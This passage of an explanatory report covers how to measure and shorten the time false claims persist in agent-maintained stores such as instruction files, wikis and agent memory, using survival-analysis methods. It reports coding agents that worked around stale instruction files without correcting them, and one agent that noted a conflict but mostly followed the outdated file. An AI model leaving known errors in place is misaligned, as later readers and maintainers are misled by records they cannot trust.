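# How long false claims last in knowledge maintained by AI agents, and how to measure and shorten that time

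## What it means for a false claim to persist, and where AI agents keep knowledge

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files, running commands or editing text, until it finishes a task. Agents write program code, encyclopedia articles, and notes about projects or users, which people and other agents later read and act on. A store is any body of recorded knowledge that people or agents consult later. It is agent-maintained when AI agents do most of the writing or revising, even if a person reviews the result. Such stores are already common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on GitHub, the largest host of software projects, showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

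A claim in a store may be false because an agent got it wrong when writing it, or because a later change made it false. Either way, the false claim persists for as long as the store records it as true. Its dwell time is the length of time it is both false and recorded as true.

### Codebases, wikis and agent memory

A codebase is the set of files that make up a piece of software. Developers keep it in a repository, which records every saved change (a commit) with its date and author. False claims can appear in the code itself, in the comments beside it, and in instruction files. A line of code that multiplies a number by 1,000, for example, encodes an assumption about the number's units. Instruction files are plain-text files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of every session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined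 2,303 instruction files and found test procedures in 75.9% of them and descriptions of the software's architecture in 68.1%. The files grow through frequent small additions and few deletions, so old lines remain. Both people and agents write them, and about a quarter of the files in Ghimire and Damian's sample entered the repository in a commit with a visible trace of an agent.

In a codebase, a false line is corrected by the commit that removes it or makes it true. How soon that happens depends a good deal on where the line is. Compilers and automated tests constantly check code and catch many mismatches quickly, as Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, but nothing runs the documentation. They call the growing gap between instruction files and the software those files describe "context rot".

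A wiki is a collection of pages that many contributors can edit, with a stored history of every version. Volunteers write Wikipedia, while a language model writes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from the company xAI. A correction is an edit that removes or rewrites the false passage, often a revert, which restores an earlier version of the page. An editor can remove a false claim without repairing the page. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes a vandal who replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with text calling him a college student and a frequent liar. Another editor deleted the false text the next day, giving it a dwell time of one day, but the introduction stayed missing for about three months.

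Agent memory is the least familiar of these stores. A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so developers give agents a place to save notes. GitHub (2026) describes one such system for its Copilot coding agents. An agent that discovers something useful about a repository saves it as a short fact and cites the lines of code that support it. Agents working later in the same repository receive the most recent facts, with instructions to check a fact's citations before relying on it and to save a corrected version if the code contradicts it. According to GitHub's documentation, repository owners can review and delete the facts, and the system deletes any fact unused for 28 days.

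Correcting a false note in an agent's memory means overwriting or deleting it. Adding a true note next to it is not enough, because a later search may return the old one. Automatic deletion also ends the dwell time, even though nobody has found the error. In a case described in *KEEPER* (2026), an agent in a kitchen recorded that it was in the bathroom and that an empty metal pot held an unknown substance. The next update corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot. Over later updates, that claim grew vague and then disappeared without an explicit correction, and the location became wrong again. The return of a corrected error is a recurrence, and a measurement that stops at the first correction misses it.

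### How an agent's memory works

The four steps of a memory system are writing, updating, retrieving and answering. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this division to locate the step at which an error arises, though it calls the writing step "extraction". An example from the tianpan.co blog post *The Agent That Memorized Your Bug* can show all four steps. The post offers the example as an illustration, not as a report of a real incident.

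In the writing step, an agent working on invoices finds that a billing service returns times in seconds, while the rest of the software expects milliseconds. It works out the conversion and saves a true note: "The billing API returns timestamps in seconds; convert before use." An agent can also save a false note at this step. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user tells an assistant that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots".

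Knowledge should be updated when the facts change. The billing team fixes its service, and times now arrive in milliseconds. A person or a program should then delete the old note, but neither does.

The retrieving step happens at the next billing task, when the system searches its notes for relevant ones and adds them to the model's input. Such searches tend to favour notes that are similar in meaning to the task, and the old note is as similar as it ever was. In the answering step, the model applies the note to the task and multiplies an already correct time by 1,000.

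The agent then writes new notes based on the results of its answers. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this cycle as a feedback loop in which one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. If the old error leads the billing agent to record that a certain customer's invoices have strange dates, deleting the original note will not remove this new error.

Chen and colleagues fed long simulated conversations to six memory systems and found that the systems did worst at updating. On the shorter of two test sets, the systems made between 5.2% and 62.1% of the required updates, and five of the six omitted more than half. Wrong updates were rare, at under 2%. However, many of the omissions did not leave an outdated fact in memory, because the system had never stored the old fact.

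Part of the difficulty is that agents are seldom told when something has changed. When the billing service starts returning correct times, it sends no message that the old behaviour has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it in words. In the paper's example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which dated from early 2026 or before and included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

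A memory can also become false without any change in the world. Many systems periodically condense and rewrite their notes, and *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeated rewriting shifted the dates of events and turned plans into completed events, or the reverse. When a model received one of these distorted notes instead of the correct one, its failure rate on questions that depended on the note rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model.

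### Dwell time and its two parts

Dwell time is the sum of detection lag and repair lag. Detection lag runs from when the claim becomes false until a person or system detects the error. Repair lag runs from then until the store no longer presents the claim as true. The billing note example, with invented dates and a copy added as a complication, illustrates both.

| Day | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
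| 0 | An agent saves the note about seconds | The note is true |
| 12 | A second agent copies it into the project's AGENTS.md | A second store now holds the claim |
| 40 | The service's team ships the fix | Both copies become false |
| 50 | The monthly billing run converts times that need no conversion | First visible symptom |
| 70 | A developer traces odd due dates to the note | Someone notices the error |
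| 75 | The developer deletes the note from the agent's memory | End of dwell time in the memory |
| 100 | A colleague deletes the line from AGENTS.md | End of dwell time for the last copy |

In the agent's memory, the false claim had a detection lag of 30 days and a repair lag of 5 days, for a dwell time of 35 days. The same claim remained in the instruction file for 60 days. Both durations are correct, so researchers have to state which one they are reporting. The rules for dating the start and end of an error need a separate section.

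Day 50 has its own row because it divides the detection lag into two parts. For the first ten days, the error had no effect on anyone's work, and only a deliberate check of the note against the service could have found it. For the next twenty, the invoices contained evidence of the error. A store needs scheduled checks if most of the lag falls in the first part, and closer review of the output if most falls in the second. Workaround notes like this one are prone to long periods with no visible effect, according to tianpan.co, because they do no harm until the agent next reaches the one operation they concern.

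Dwell times vary widely, even within one kind of claim. Ghimire and Damian traced 1,151 lines in instruction files naming a file or folder that was later moved or deleted. Developers or their agents corrected 706 of them, most in the same commit that changed the code, which made their dwell time effectively zero. The other 445 were still there when observation ended, a median of 59 days after they had become false, so an average over both groups would describe neither. The 59 days are a minimum, because the lines remained for an unknown time afterward. Statisticians call this censoring, and estimating dwell time despite it takes special methods.

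This report separates the two lags because agents often notice an error without repairing it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs in three real projects, each with an outdated line in its instruction file. One file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents ran the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs, usually found the right folder within a few steps, and fixed the bug, but none of them corrected the instruction file. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that the agent Claude Code reported in its final reply that the instruction file disagreed with the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file.

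The experimenters asked the agents to fix bugs and add features, not to maintain the files, so these results don't show that agents can't maintain them. Agents can repair false claims when their instructions call for it. GitHub planted false facts in Copilot's memory and reports that agents consistently caught and replaced them. Those facts were easy to catch, though, because they contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub also published no counts.

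### Why an error rate alone misleads

People usually judge a store by sampling its claims and reporting the share that are false. That share depends heavily on the unit counted. Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker over the instruction files of 356 repositories and flagged at least one outdated reference in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of the references were flagged. In a hand-checked sample, about a third of the flagged items were false alarms or unclear. Neither percentage reflects how long a reference has been outdated, so one that went stale yesterday counts the same as one that went stale last year.

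In epidemiology, the prevalence of a disease is the share of people who have it at a given moment. When numbers are stable, prevalence equals the rate of new cases multiplied by their average duration, according to the public-health training site HealthKnowledge. A cold and a chronic illness can therefore have the same prevalence. The same applies to stores of knowledge. Suppose one store takes in 50 false claims a day and corrects each after a day, while another takes in one a day and corrects it after 50 days. Each holds 50 false claims on any given day, so you could not tell them apart from a sample. More accurate writing would help the first store. The second already takes in few errors, so it would gain more from finding old ones sooner.

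The harm a false claim does also depends on how often it is read, so a rough measure of exposure multiplies each claim's dwell time by its daily reads, by people or agents, and adds up the results. On Wikipedia between 2002 and 2006, Priedhorsky and colleagues found that about 5% of all page versions were damaged, but only 0.37% of page views landed on a damaged version, because editors repaired 42% of incidents before more than about one person had seen them. Much of the harm came from exceptions such as the article "Message", which stayed blank for 35 hours and some 120,000 views after somebody deleted all its text. The article had many readers but was edited only about once every 19 days. These figures cover every sort of damage, including nonsense and deletions; misinformation appeared in 20% of the incidents that the researchers classified by hand. The method also counts only damage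 that an editor eventually reverted, so it misses falsehoods that nobody caught.

Even how often an agent reads a false claim is only a proxy for how often it acts on it. Agents load an instruction file in every session, but most sessions don't use most of its lines. In experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents acted on the outdated test command in nearly every run, but they never acted on an outdated code location because the bugs they had to fix didn't require it. Similarly, the billing note causes harm only once a month, even if an agent loads it many times a day.

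### Human-kept records as comparisons

Agent-maintained stores are young. The median instruction file in Ghimire and Damian's study had 67 days of history, too little to observe an error that lasts a year. Older records maintained by people can fill some of the gap if they are dated. For software written by people, commit histories date the faulty line and bug reports date its discovery, so both lags are visible. Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so its known hoaxes have a start and an end date. Retracted scientific papers have a publication date and a retraction date, and the papers that cite them act as copies that remain after the correction, much like the line in AGENTS.md.

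How well these comparisons apply depends mostly on who reads the records. A person who can't find a folder named in a project's documentation may ask a colleague, and the question can lead to a correction. Coding agents that couldn't find the folder searched for it, finished the job and left the incorrect line in place for the next session. Evidence from human records may therefore overstate how useful detection is when the readers are agents that nobody has told to fix the errors they find.

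## Deciding what counts as false, when it began and when it ended

To measure a dwell time, a researcher has to establish that a claim is false, when it became false, and when it was corrected in or removed from the store. Each step requires judgment, so two careful people can get different dwell times from the same history.

### Breaking text into claims

A paragraph in a wiki or an instruction file usually makes several claims, some true and some false, so researchers work with atomic claims, which each state one fact and make sense without the text around them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had one language model extract such claims from encyclopedia articles that other models had written from memory. They prompted the model to extract up to ten claims per article and to skip opinions, hedged language and vague statements. Each claim had to name its subject, state a single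 fact, and be something a reference work could confirm or contradict.

This method extracts one claim from the billing note ("The billing API returns timestamps in seconds; convert before use"), which is that the billing API returns timestamps in seconds. "Convert before use" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, though it is good advice only while the claim holds. If the text gives a date, the claim has to keep it, because "in March the API returned seconds" remains true after the billing team changes the unit, while "the API returns seconds" becomes false.

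The method needs some changes before it can measure dwell time. A sample of ten claims is enough to estimate an article's accuracy, but it leaves most of a long article untracked. Extracting claims afresh from every version of a page produces different wordings, which makes the claims hard to match across versions. And because the prompt drops vague statements, a false claim that an agent rewrites as a vague one would disappear from the list, as if it had been deleted from the page.

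It is safer to extract the claims once and then look for each of them in every later version. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, built a similar comparison into a system for updating documents. The system takes claims from new sources and labels each one as covered by the existing document, in conflict with it, or absent from it. If a researcher compared an old claim with a newer version of its page, the same labels would show whether the page still makes the claim, contradicts it, or has dropped it.

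### Judging claims against evidence

In *LLMpedia*, a language model compares each claim with reference text and labels it supported, refuted, or insufficient evidence. Saeed and Razniewski searched for the reference text using only the article's subject, so the article's wording could not influence which evidence they found.

AI judges have trouble telling evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't mention it. If an article dates a school to 1920, a source that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that only describes the school's art courses neither supports nor refutes it. Even with a prompt that states this rule and gives worked examples, a human reviewer agreed with only 81.8% of the "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 7 out of 10 of those based on other websites. The reviewer agreed with 87.9% and 93.3% of the "supported" verdicts, respectively.

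Mistakes by the judge matter more for dwell time than for an error rate. Nobody corrects a true claim, so one that the judge wrongly marks as false will look like an error that is never corrected. The longest dwell times in a study therefore most need checking by hand.

Judges can also miss errors. In a random sample of articles written by GPT-5 mini, Saeed and Razniewski's judge labeled 68.4% of claims as supported by Wikipedia and 1.2% as refuted. If only 2% of the supported claims were false, the number of false claims would more than double. Detecting a rate that low would require hand-checking several hundred "supported" verdicts, but the reviewer checked only 33 of those based on Wikipedia.

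How well AI judges agree with people depends on the task. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search results, reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between its judge and the majority of three people. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which checked the details of bibliography entries, reports 0.67. The judges in *LLMpedia* and *Verified Misguidance* were small, cheap models, and stronger ones are now available, but researchers still have to test their judge on the claims they are studying.

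A judge is often unnecessary. In the bibliography study, a simple text comparison settled 94.1% of the entries' fields, and a model judged the rest. For a codebase, a program can check whether a file exists or a command runs, and one test call to the billing service would show which unit it returns.

The evidence also has to match the date of the version under review. A page from 2023 may have been right about a company's chief executive even if evidence from 2026 names somebody else.

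### False when written, or made false later

A claim that was wrong from the start has been false since someone saved it, and the store's history usually gives that date. If a later event made the claim false, the date has to come from a record of that event, which may not exist. Martin and Van Durme draw a related distinction, taken from formal theories of belief, between revision, which adds knowledge about an unchanged world, and update, which brings a document into line with a changed one. More careful checking at the time of writing prevents claims that are wrong from the start, but it can't prevent a true claim from becoming false later, as when a company moves its offices.

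In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found both sorts in Wikidata, a free database of facts that people and bots maintain. Wikidata held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, according to *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021). Li needed obscure facts with reliable answers to test how much language models know, so he checked Wikidata's answers against the web. Some types of fact passed more often than others.

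| Type of fact | Share that passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None |
| Year of founding | About 95% | Li's own program read the wrong date field |
| Sculptor of a work | About 70% | The entry names the bronze foundry |
| Screenwriter of a film | 50% | The entry names the author of the original story |
| Company headquarters | 25% | The company has moved |

About 75% of the headquarters entries were out of date, often by years. A film's credits don't normally change after its release, so the incorrect screenwriter entries were false from the day someone added them.

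The headquarters figure is rough. Li made about 120 manual checks across all types of fact, so few can have concerned headquarters, and he deliberately chose obscure subjects. He also recorded only how many entries were stale when he looked, so calculating dwell times would require finding out when each company moved.

Li also found many answers that looked wrong but weren't. "Stone Bridge" could be a place in several countries. Loaita Cay, a small island that Wikidata assigns to Vietnam, is also claimed by China and the Philippines. The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, and naming any one of them is correct. In another case, Li's program recorded 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, while Wikidata gave 1947. A study of dwell time needs a category for claims that nobody can settle and should leave those claims out of the calculation.

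### Dating the start in a codebase

Git, the program that most software projects use to record their commits, has a command called git blame. For each line of a file, it lists the commit that last changed that line. The SZZ algorithm, published in 2005, uses this kind of list to work backward from a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, describe the steps:

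1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, by searching commit messages for the number of a bug report.
2. Compare the file before and after the fix. The lines that the fix deleted or changed are the suspects.
3. In the version just before the fix, look up the commit that last changed each suspect line.
4. Discard any suspect line written after the bug report, since it can't have caused the bug. The remaining commits count as the ones that introduced it, and their dates are the start dates.

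SZZ assumes that the commit that added the lines a fix removes also introduced the error. This is reasonable for a claim that was false when written, but it gives the wrong start date for a claim that became false later. In the billing example, a colleague deleted the false line from AGENTS.md on day 100. SZZ would trace the line to day 12, when an agent added it, and give a dwell time of 88 days. But the line was true until day 40, so the actual dwell time is 60 days. A claim like this one becomes false on the date when the thing it describes changes. Ghimire and Damian, for example, could date their outdated file paths by the commit that moved or deleted the file.

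Even when the assumption holds, the dates are uncertain, because Git offers four algorithms for the comparison in step 2 and they can give different results that are all technically correct. Nugroho and colleagues ran SZZ on ten projects with the default algorithm, Myers, and again with Histogram. Switching algorithms changed the results for an average of 9.7% of bug-fixing commits, with a range of 6.0% to 13.3% across projects. Myers often matches up blank lines and brackets, which can make an unchanged line look deleted, while Histogram matches the rarest lines first. In 243 code files where the two algorithms disagreed, the researchers judged Histogram's output better in 62.6% and Myers's in 16.9%, and they recommend Histogram.

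Step 3 can give a date that is too late, because git blame finds the last change to a line, even a trivial one. If a developer changes the indentation of a false line a year after an agent wrote it, the error will appear a year younger than it is. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) notes that changes that only tidy the code account for a sizeable share of the lines SZZ flags. It helps to track the line itself through moves and renamed files instead of relying on its line number. Variants of SZZ also differ on which commit to choose. The original takes the most recent commit to touch the line, while V-SZZ, a version for security flaws, uses the similarity between lines to find the earliest (*MAS-SZZ*, 2026). Running both gives a range for the start date, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single day.

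SZZ cannot date some errors. If a developer fixes a bug by adding a missing safety check, the fix removes no lines for SZZ to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, describes this gap. Leaving such errors out will distort the results if missing code tends to go unnoticed for longer than wrong code.

The first step is also prone to error, because not every commit labelled as a fix is one. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a third of bug reports were misclassified. In their own test, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels of a commit's purpose (kappa 0.38). Language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.69 to 0.72).

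The true origin of a bug is seldom known, so it is hard to tell how often SZZ gets the date right. For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues built a test set from fixes in which the developers themselves named the commit that had introduced the bug. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), two decades of refinements have added only 5 to 10 percentage points to the algorithm's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Anyone who relies on SZZ should therefore date a sample of errors by hand and report how far the two sets of dates differ.

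### Dating the start in a wiki or an agent's memory

A claim that was false when written starts with the first version of the page that makes it. Wikis keep every version, so a researcher can find the first one by working backward through the page's history. Searching for the exact words isn't enough, because the search will stop at the last rewording, much as git blame stops at a change of indentation. Wikipedia records which words an edit changed but not which claims, as Martin and Van Durme point out, so a person or a model has to look for the claim in each version. Wikidata is easier to work with because it stores each fact as a separate statement.

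The date of an event in the outside world, such as a company's move, has to come from a press release or a similar record, because the page's history doesn't show it. When no record gives the exact day, the researcher should note the last date the claim was known to be true and the first date it was known to be false, and assume it became false somewhere between them.

Many systems overwrite old notes, so agent memory often has no history. The analysis in *KEEPER* depended on having the memory before each update, what the agent observed, and the memory after the update. In the system studied, a model writes each new memory from the previous memory, the agent's last action and its latest observation. Only the previous memory shows whether a false claim in the new memory was carried over or introduced in that update.

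A memory system that is meant to support such measurements should log:

- the full text of each note before and after every change, with the time
- the observation, document or other note that the change was based on
- every deletion, including automatic ones, and the reason for it
- every occasion on which an agent retrieved the note

If notes cite the lines of code that support them, as GitHub's do, a researcher can easily find when many errors began. The researcher looks for the first commit that changed the cited lines and checks whether it made the note false.

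### Dating the end

A false claim can leave a store in several ways. In a correction, the true claim replaces the false one, as when someone changes "seconds" to "milliseconds" in the billing note. In a deletion, a person or a rule removes the claim and puts nothing in its place, so it no longer misleads future readers, but they don't learn the truth.

Silent omission happens when an agent rewrites its notes and leaves out a false claim without indicating that it noticed the error. The dwell time has an end, but the researcher can't divide it into detection lag and repair lag, because the agent may never have detected the error.

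An edit can also dilute a false claim, for example by changing "the billing API returns seconds" to "billing timestamps may need conversion". The new sentence is too vague to call true or false, but it could still mislead an agent. One solution is to record both the date of the last version that clearly makes the false claim and the date of the first version that contains no trace of it.

The kitchen agent example in *KEEPER* includes most of these endings. The agent's memory held two false claims, one about its location and one about the contents of the pot. A single observation contradicted both, but the next update corrected only the location. The claim about the pot lasted several more updates before becoming vague and then disappearing, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The location claim later became false again, although the agent had not moved.

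Recording only whether each update fixed the memory would miss that one update corrected one claim and left the other false. When each claim is tracked separately, the claim about the location was false for two separate periods, and the claim about the pot was false for one long period that ended when it was diluted and then omitted. When a false claim returns after being corrected, as the location claim did, a study should report both the time to the first correction and the total time the claim was false. The researchers picked this run after the fact, and the agent used a small language model, so the run shows that these endings occur but not how often.

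Counting an omission as a correction would also reward forgetting. A memory that discards everything after each task would have very short dwell times but be useless. *KEEPER* therefore recommends measuring both how many true claims survive and how long false ones last.

AI judges are less reliable on vague text, so people should check suspected cases of dilution. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tested an AI judge on answers from systems that search a knowledge base, including systems working from planted false text. The judge's F1 score was 0.93 for confidently wrong answers but 0.79 for answers that hedged.

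### A coding sheet for the billing note

A coding sheet records these decisions for each copy of a claim so that others can check them. The sheet below uses the invented dates from the billing example and assumes observation ended on day 120.

| Entry | Note in the agent's memory | Line in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The billing API returns timestamps in seconds | The same |
| Entered the store | Day 0 | Day 12 |
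| Source | The agent's own work on invoices | The memory note |
| Verdict | Refuted | Refuted |
| Evidence | A test call returns milliseconds | The same |
| Type of error | Made false later | Made false later |
| Start | Day 40, from the billing team's release log | Day 40, from the same log |
| Detection | Day 70 | Day 70 |
| End | Day 75 | Day 100 |
| Type of ending | Deletion | Deletion |
| Detection lag | 30 days | 30 days |
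| Repair lag | 5 days | 30 days |
| Dwell time | 35 days | 60 days |
| Recurrence | None by day 120 | None by day 120 |

The detection date for AGENTS.md depends on how the study defines detection, which it has to decide in advance. Here, a claim is detected when someone knows it is false, which happened on day 70 for both copies. If detection required someone to find the copy in AGENTS.md, the date could be as late as day 100, and nearly all of the repair lag would become detection lag.

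The researcher needs the release log to find the start date. Without it, they would know only that the monthly billing run was correct around day 20 and wrong on day 50, so the dwell time in the agent's memory could be anything from 25 to 55 days.

Each note that an agent derives from a false claim, such as the note about a customer's strange invoice dates, needs its own column. That column lists the memory note as the source and has its own start and end.

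## Estimating dwell time when many errors have not been found

A completed coding sheet gives an exact dwell time only for a false claim that has left the store. For a claim that is still there, it gives a minimum, and an error that nobody has found has no sheet. Averaging only the exact dwell times usually underestimates how long false claims last. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a study or never see a doctor, and most of the methods below come from medicine.

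### Survival curves and censoring

The survival function, S(t), is the share of false claims still uncorrected at age t, where age is counted from the day a claim became false. The survival curve plots S(t) against t. The hazard at age t is the rate at which maintainers correct claims that are still uncorrected at that age. A claim is right-censored if observation ends before maintainers correct it.

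Suppose 100 false claims enter a store on the same day, and maintainers correct 40 of them in the first month. Another 20 then become unobservable because their repositories are made private. In the second month, maintainers correct 10 of the 40 that are still observable.

| Month | Standing and in view at the start | Corrected | Hazard | Survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
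| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The last column comes from the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve from censored data:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over every correction time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of corrections at time tᵢ, nᵢ is the number of claims uncorrected and still under observation just before tᵢ, and ∏ means to multiply the terms. After two months, S is (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 10/40), or 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The 20 censored claims are included in nᵢ for month 1, when the researcher could still observe them, but not for month 2.

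The median dwell time is the age at which the curve first falls to 0.50 or below, which is month 2. Counting only the 50 corrected claims lowers the median to month 1, because maintainers corrected 40 of them that month. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured this bias on 1,000 simulated cases with a true median of 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 25.09, while the estimate without the censored cases was 22.06.

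The estimate of 0.45 assumes that maintainers corrected the lost claims at the same rate as those that stayed under observation. If they corrected none of the 20 claims lost in month 2, true survival would be 0.50, and if they corrected all 20, it would be 0.30. A researcher should therefore check why claims left observation. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.34 to 0.56. Because that interval includes 0.50, the median could lie beyond month 2.

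Sometimes maintainers correct fewer than half the claims before a study ends, so the survival curve never falls to 50% and gives no median. The researcher can instead report the share of claims still uncorrected at fixed ages, or the average time that claims stood within a fixed period, which equals the area under the curve over that period. If corrections in the example came at the end of each month, claims stood for an average of 1 + 0.60 = 1.6 months of the first two.

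The hazard in the example fell from 0.40 to 0.25. A hazard can fall like this even if no error becomes harder to find as it ages. If a store holds both obvious and obscure errors, maintainers remove the obvious ones first, and mostly obscure ones remain.

### Why a snapshot over-represents long-lived errors

Suppose 10 errors enter a store every day, of which nine last a day and one lasts a year. On any given day, the store holds that day's nine short-lived errors and the 365 long-lived ones that entered over the past year. Long-lived errors therefore make up 98% of the 374 errors in the store, but only 10% of the errors that enter it. The median error entering the store lasts one day, but a researcher who samples the store on one day and follows those errors until none remain would find an average dwell time of 356 days.

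The epidemiologists' relation between prevalence and duration gives the same total, and it can be derived by counting errors of each age. If λ errors enter each day, then the share S(a) of those that entered a days ago is still standing. Adding up all the ages gives:

stock = λ × [S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …] = arrival rate × mean dwell time

The sum in brackets equals the mean dwell time because each error contributes to it once for every day the error lasts. In the example, the mean is (9 × 1 + 1 × 365) / 10 = 37.4 days, and 10 × 37.4 = 374. Hospitals use the same relation. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* (Vekaria, Overton and colleagues, 2021) combined admissions with lengths of stay to predict how many beds patients would occupy.

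The formula holds only if errors have entered at a steady rate for longer than the longest-lived error lasts. In a store 67 days old (the median age of the instruction files in Ghimire and Damian's study), the example would have 9 + 67 = 76 standing errors. Dividing by 10 arrivals a day would give a mean dwell time of 7.6 days, about a fifth of the true figure.

A snapshot is still useful if the researcher can date each error's start and then follow it. An error that was 100 days old at the snapshot should enter the Kaplan-Meier calculation at age 100, because the researcher would never have seen it if someone had corrected it sooner. Statisticians call this late entry left truncation. In a second simulation by Alligon and colleagues, the true median was 25. Ignoring late entry gave an estimate of 31.25, while adjusting for it gave 24.44.

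A related mistake can affect comparisons between errors. One study found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors, but a reanalysis that accounted for winners having to live long enough to win found no significant difference. Similarly, errors that agents have copied elsewhere will seem to last longer than uncopied ones, because an error has to last long enough to be copied. The time before an error is copied should count toward the uncopied group.

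### Why corrected errors make recent ones look short-lived

Bug trackers and lists of known hoaxes contain only errors that someone has found, and the SZZ algorithm dates only errors that a developer has already corrected. Errors that nobody has yet found, or in the case of SZZ corrected, are missing from the data. Statisticians call this right truncation. A censored error, by contrast, appears in the data with a minimum dwell time.

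Suppose half of all errors last one month and half last ten, and a researcher collects every correction made up to December 31. By then, maintainers have corrected all the errors that entered on January 1, which lasted 5.5 months on average. But they have corrected only the short-lived half of the errors that entered on October 1, so the average for corrected errors from that date is one month. Correction seems to have become more than five times faster, although its speed has not changed.

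*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early estimate put COVID-19's average incubation period at 3.49 days. Adjusting for truncation raised it to 4.69 days, enough to lengthen the recommended quarantine from 10 days to 14. The bias is worse when cases are increasing, because more of them are recent. Many agent-maintained stores are growing fast, so their dwell-time estimates may have the same problem.

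It is best to list errors when they enter and keep the uncorrected ones as censored cases. Researchers can then compare groups at the same age, for example by the share corrected within 60 days among errors that entered at least 60 days ago. If only corrected errors are available, they can leave out recent ones. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) did this with recent papers.

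### Stores that researchers check only periodically

If a store keeps no history, a researcher may know only that a claim was absent on day 0, present on days 30 and 60, and gone by day 90. It entered in the first month and left in the third, so if it was false from the start, its dwell time is between 30 and 90 days. Knowing only such a range is called interval censoring. Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing the range with its midpoint, because that can bias the result, and recommend methods that use both limits.

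Periodic checks also miss errors that enter and leave the store between checks. In the earlier example, 270 one-day errors enter the store in a 30-day month, but a monthly check would find only the nine present that day. It would find all the year-long errors that entered that month, so short-lived errors would seem rarer than they are.

### Comparing groups of errors

Researchers often want to know whether one kind of error lasts longer than another, such as errors written by agents and errors written by people. Cox regression answers this with the model:

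h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for errors written by people, and x is 1 for errors written by agents and 0 for the rest. The hazard ratio is exp(β). If maintainers correct 10 in every 1,000 standing human errors on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they correct 8 in every 1,000 agent errors of the same age. The model assumes that this ratio is the same at every age. If the two survival curves cross, the ratio changes with age, and the researcher should estimate a separate one for each period.

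Differences between repositories can distort the comparison. Suppose maintainers correct 50% of the errors in one repository within a month and 10% in another, no matter who wrote them. If agents wrote 90 of 100 errors in the first and 10 of 100 in the second, the pooled one-month correction rate would be 46% for agent errors and 14% for human ones. A stratified Cox model avoids this by giving each repository its own h₀(t), so that it compares errors only with others in the same repository.

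Errors in the same repository or wiki are also not independent. A single commit may correct a hundred lines, and one editor may remove the same false date from fifty pages. Treating each correction as separate evidence makes estimates look far more precise than they are. Rahman and colleagues compared how soon later commits changed agents' and people's code, using 644,177 lines. When they treated every line as independent, the 95% interval for one hazard ratio was 0.882 to 0.910. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, the interval was 0.425 to 1.889, which is consistent with agents' lines changing at less than half the rate of people's or at nearly twice the rate.

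Researchers can allow for this by clustering standard errors by repository, or by repeatedly resampling whole repositories and refitting the model. The number of repositories then limits precision more than the number of errors does. A study with few repositories may find no difference only because it could not have detected one.

### Deleted pages and returning errors

An error's dwell time also ends when someone deletes the whole wiki page for another reason. In a study of how well maintainers find and fix errors, however, deletion is a competing event, because the error can no longer be corrected.

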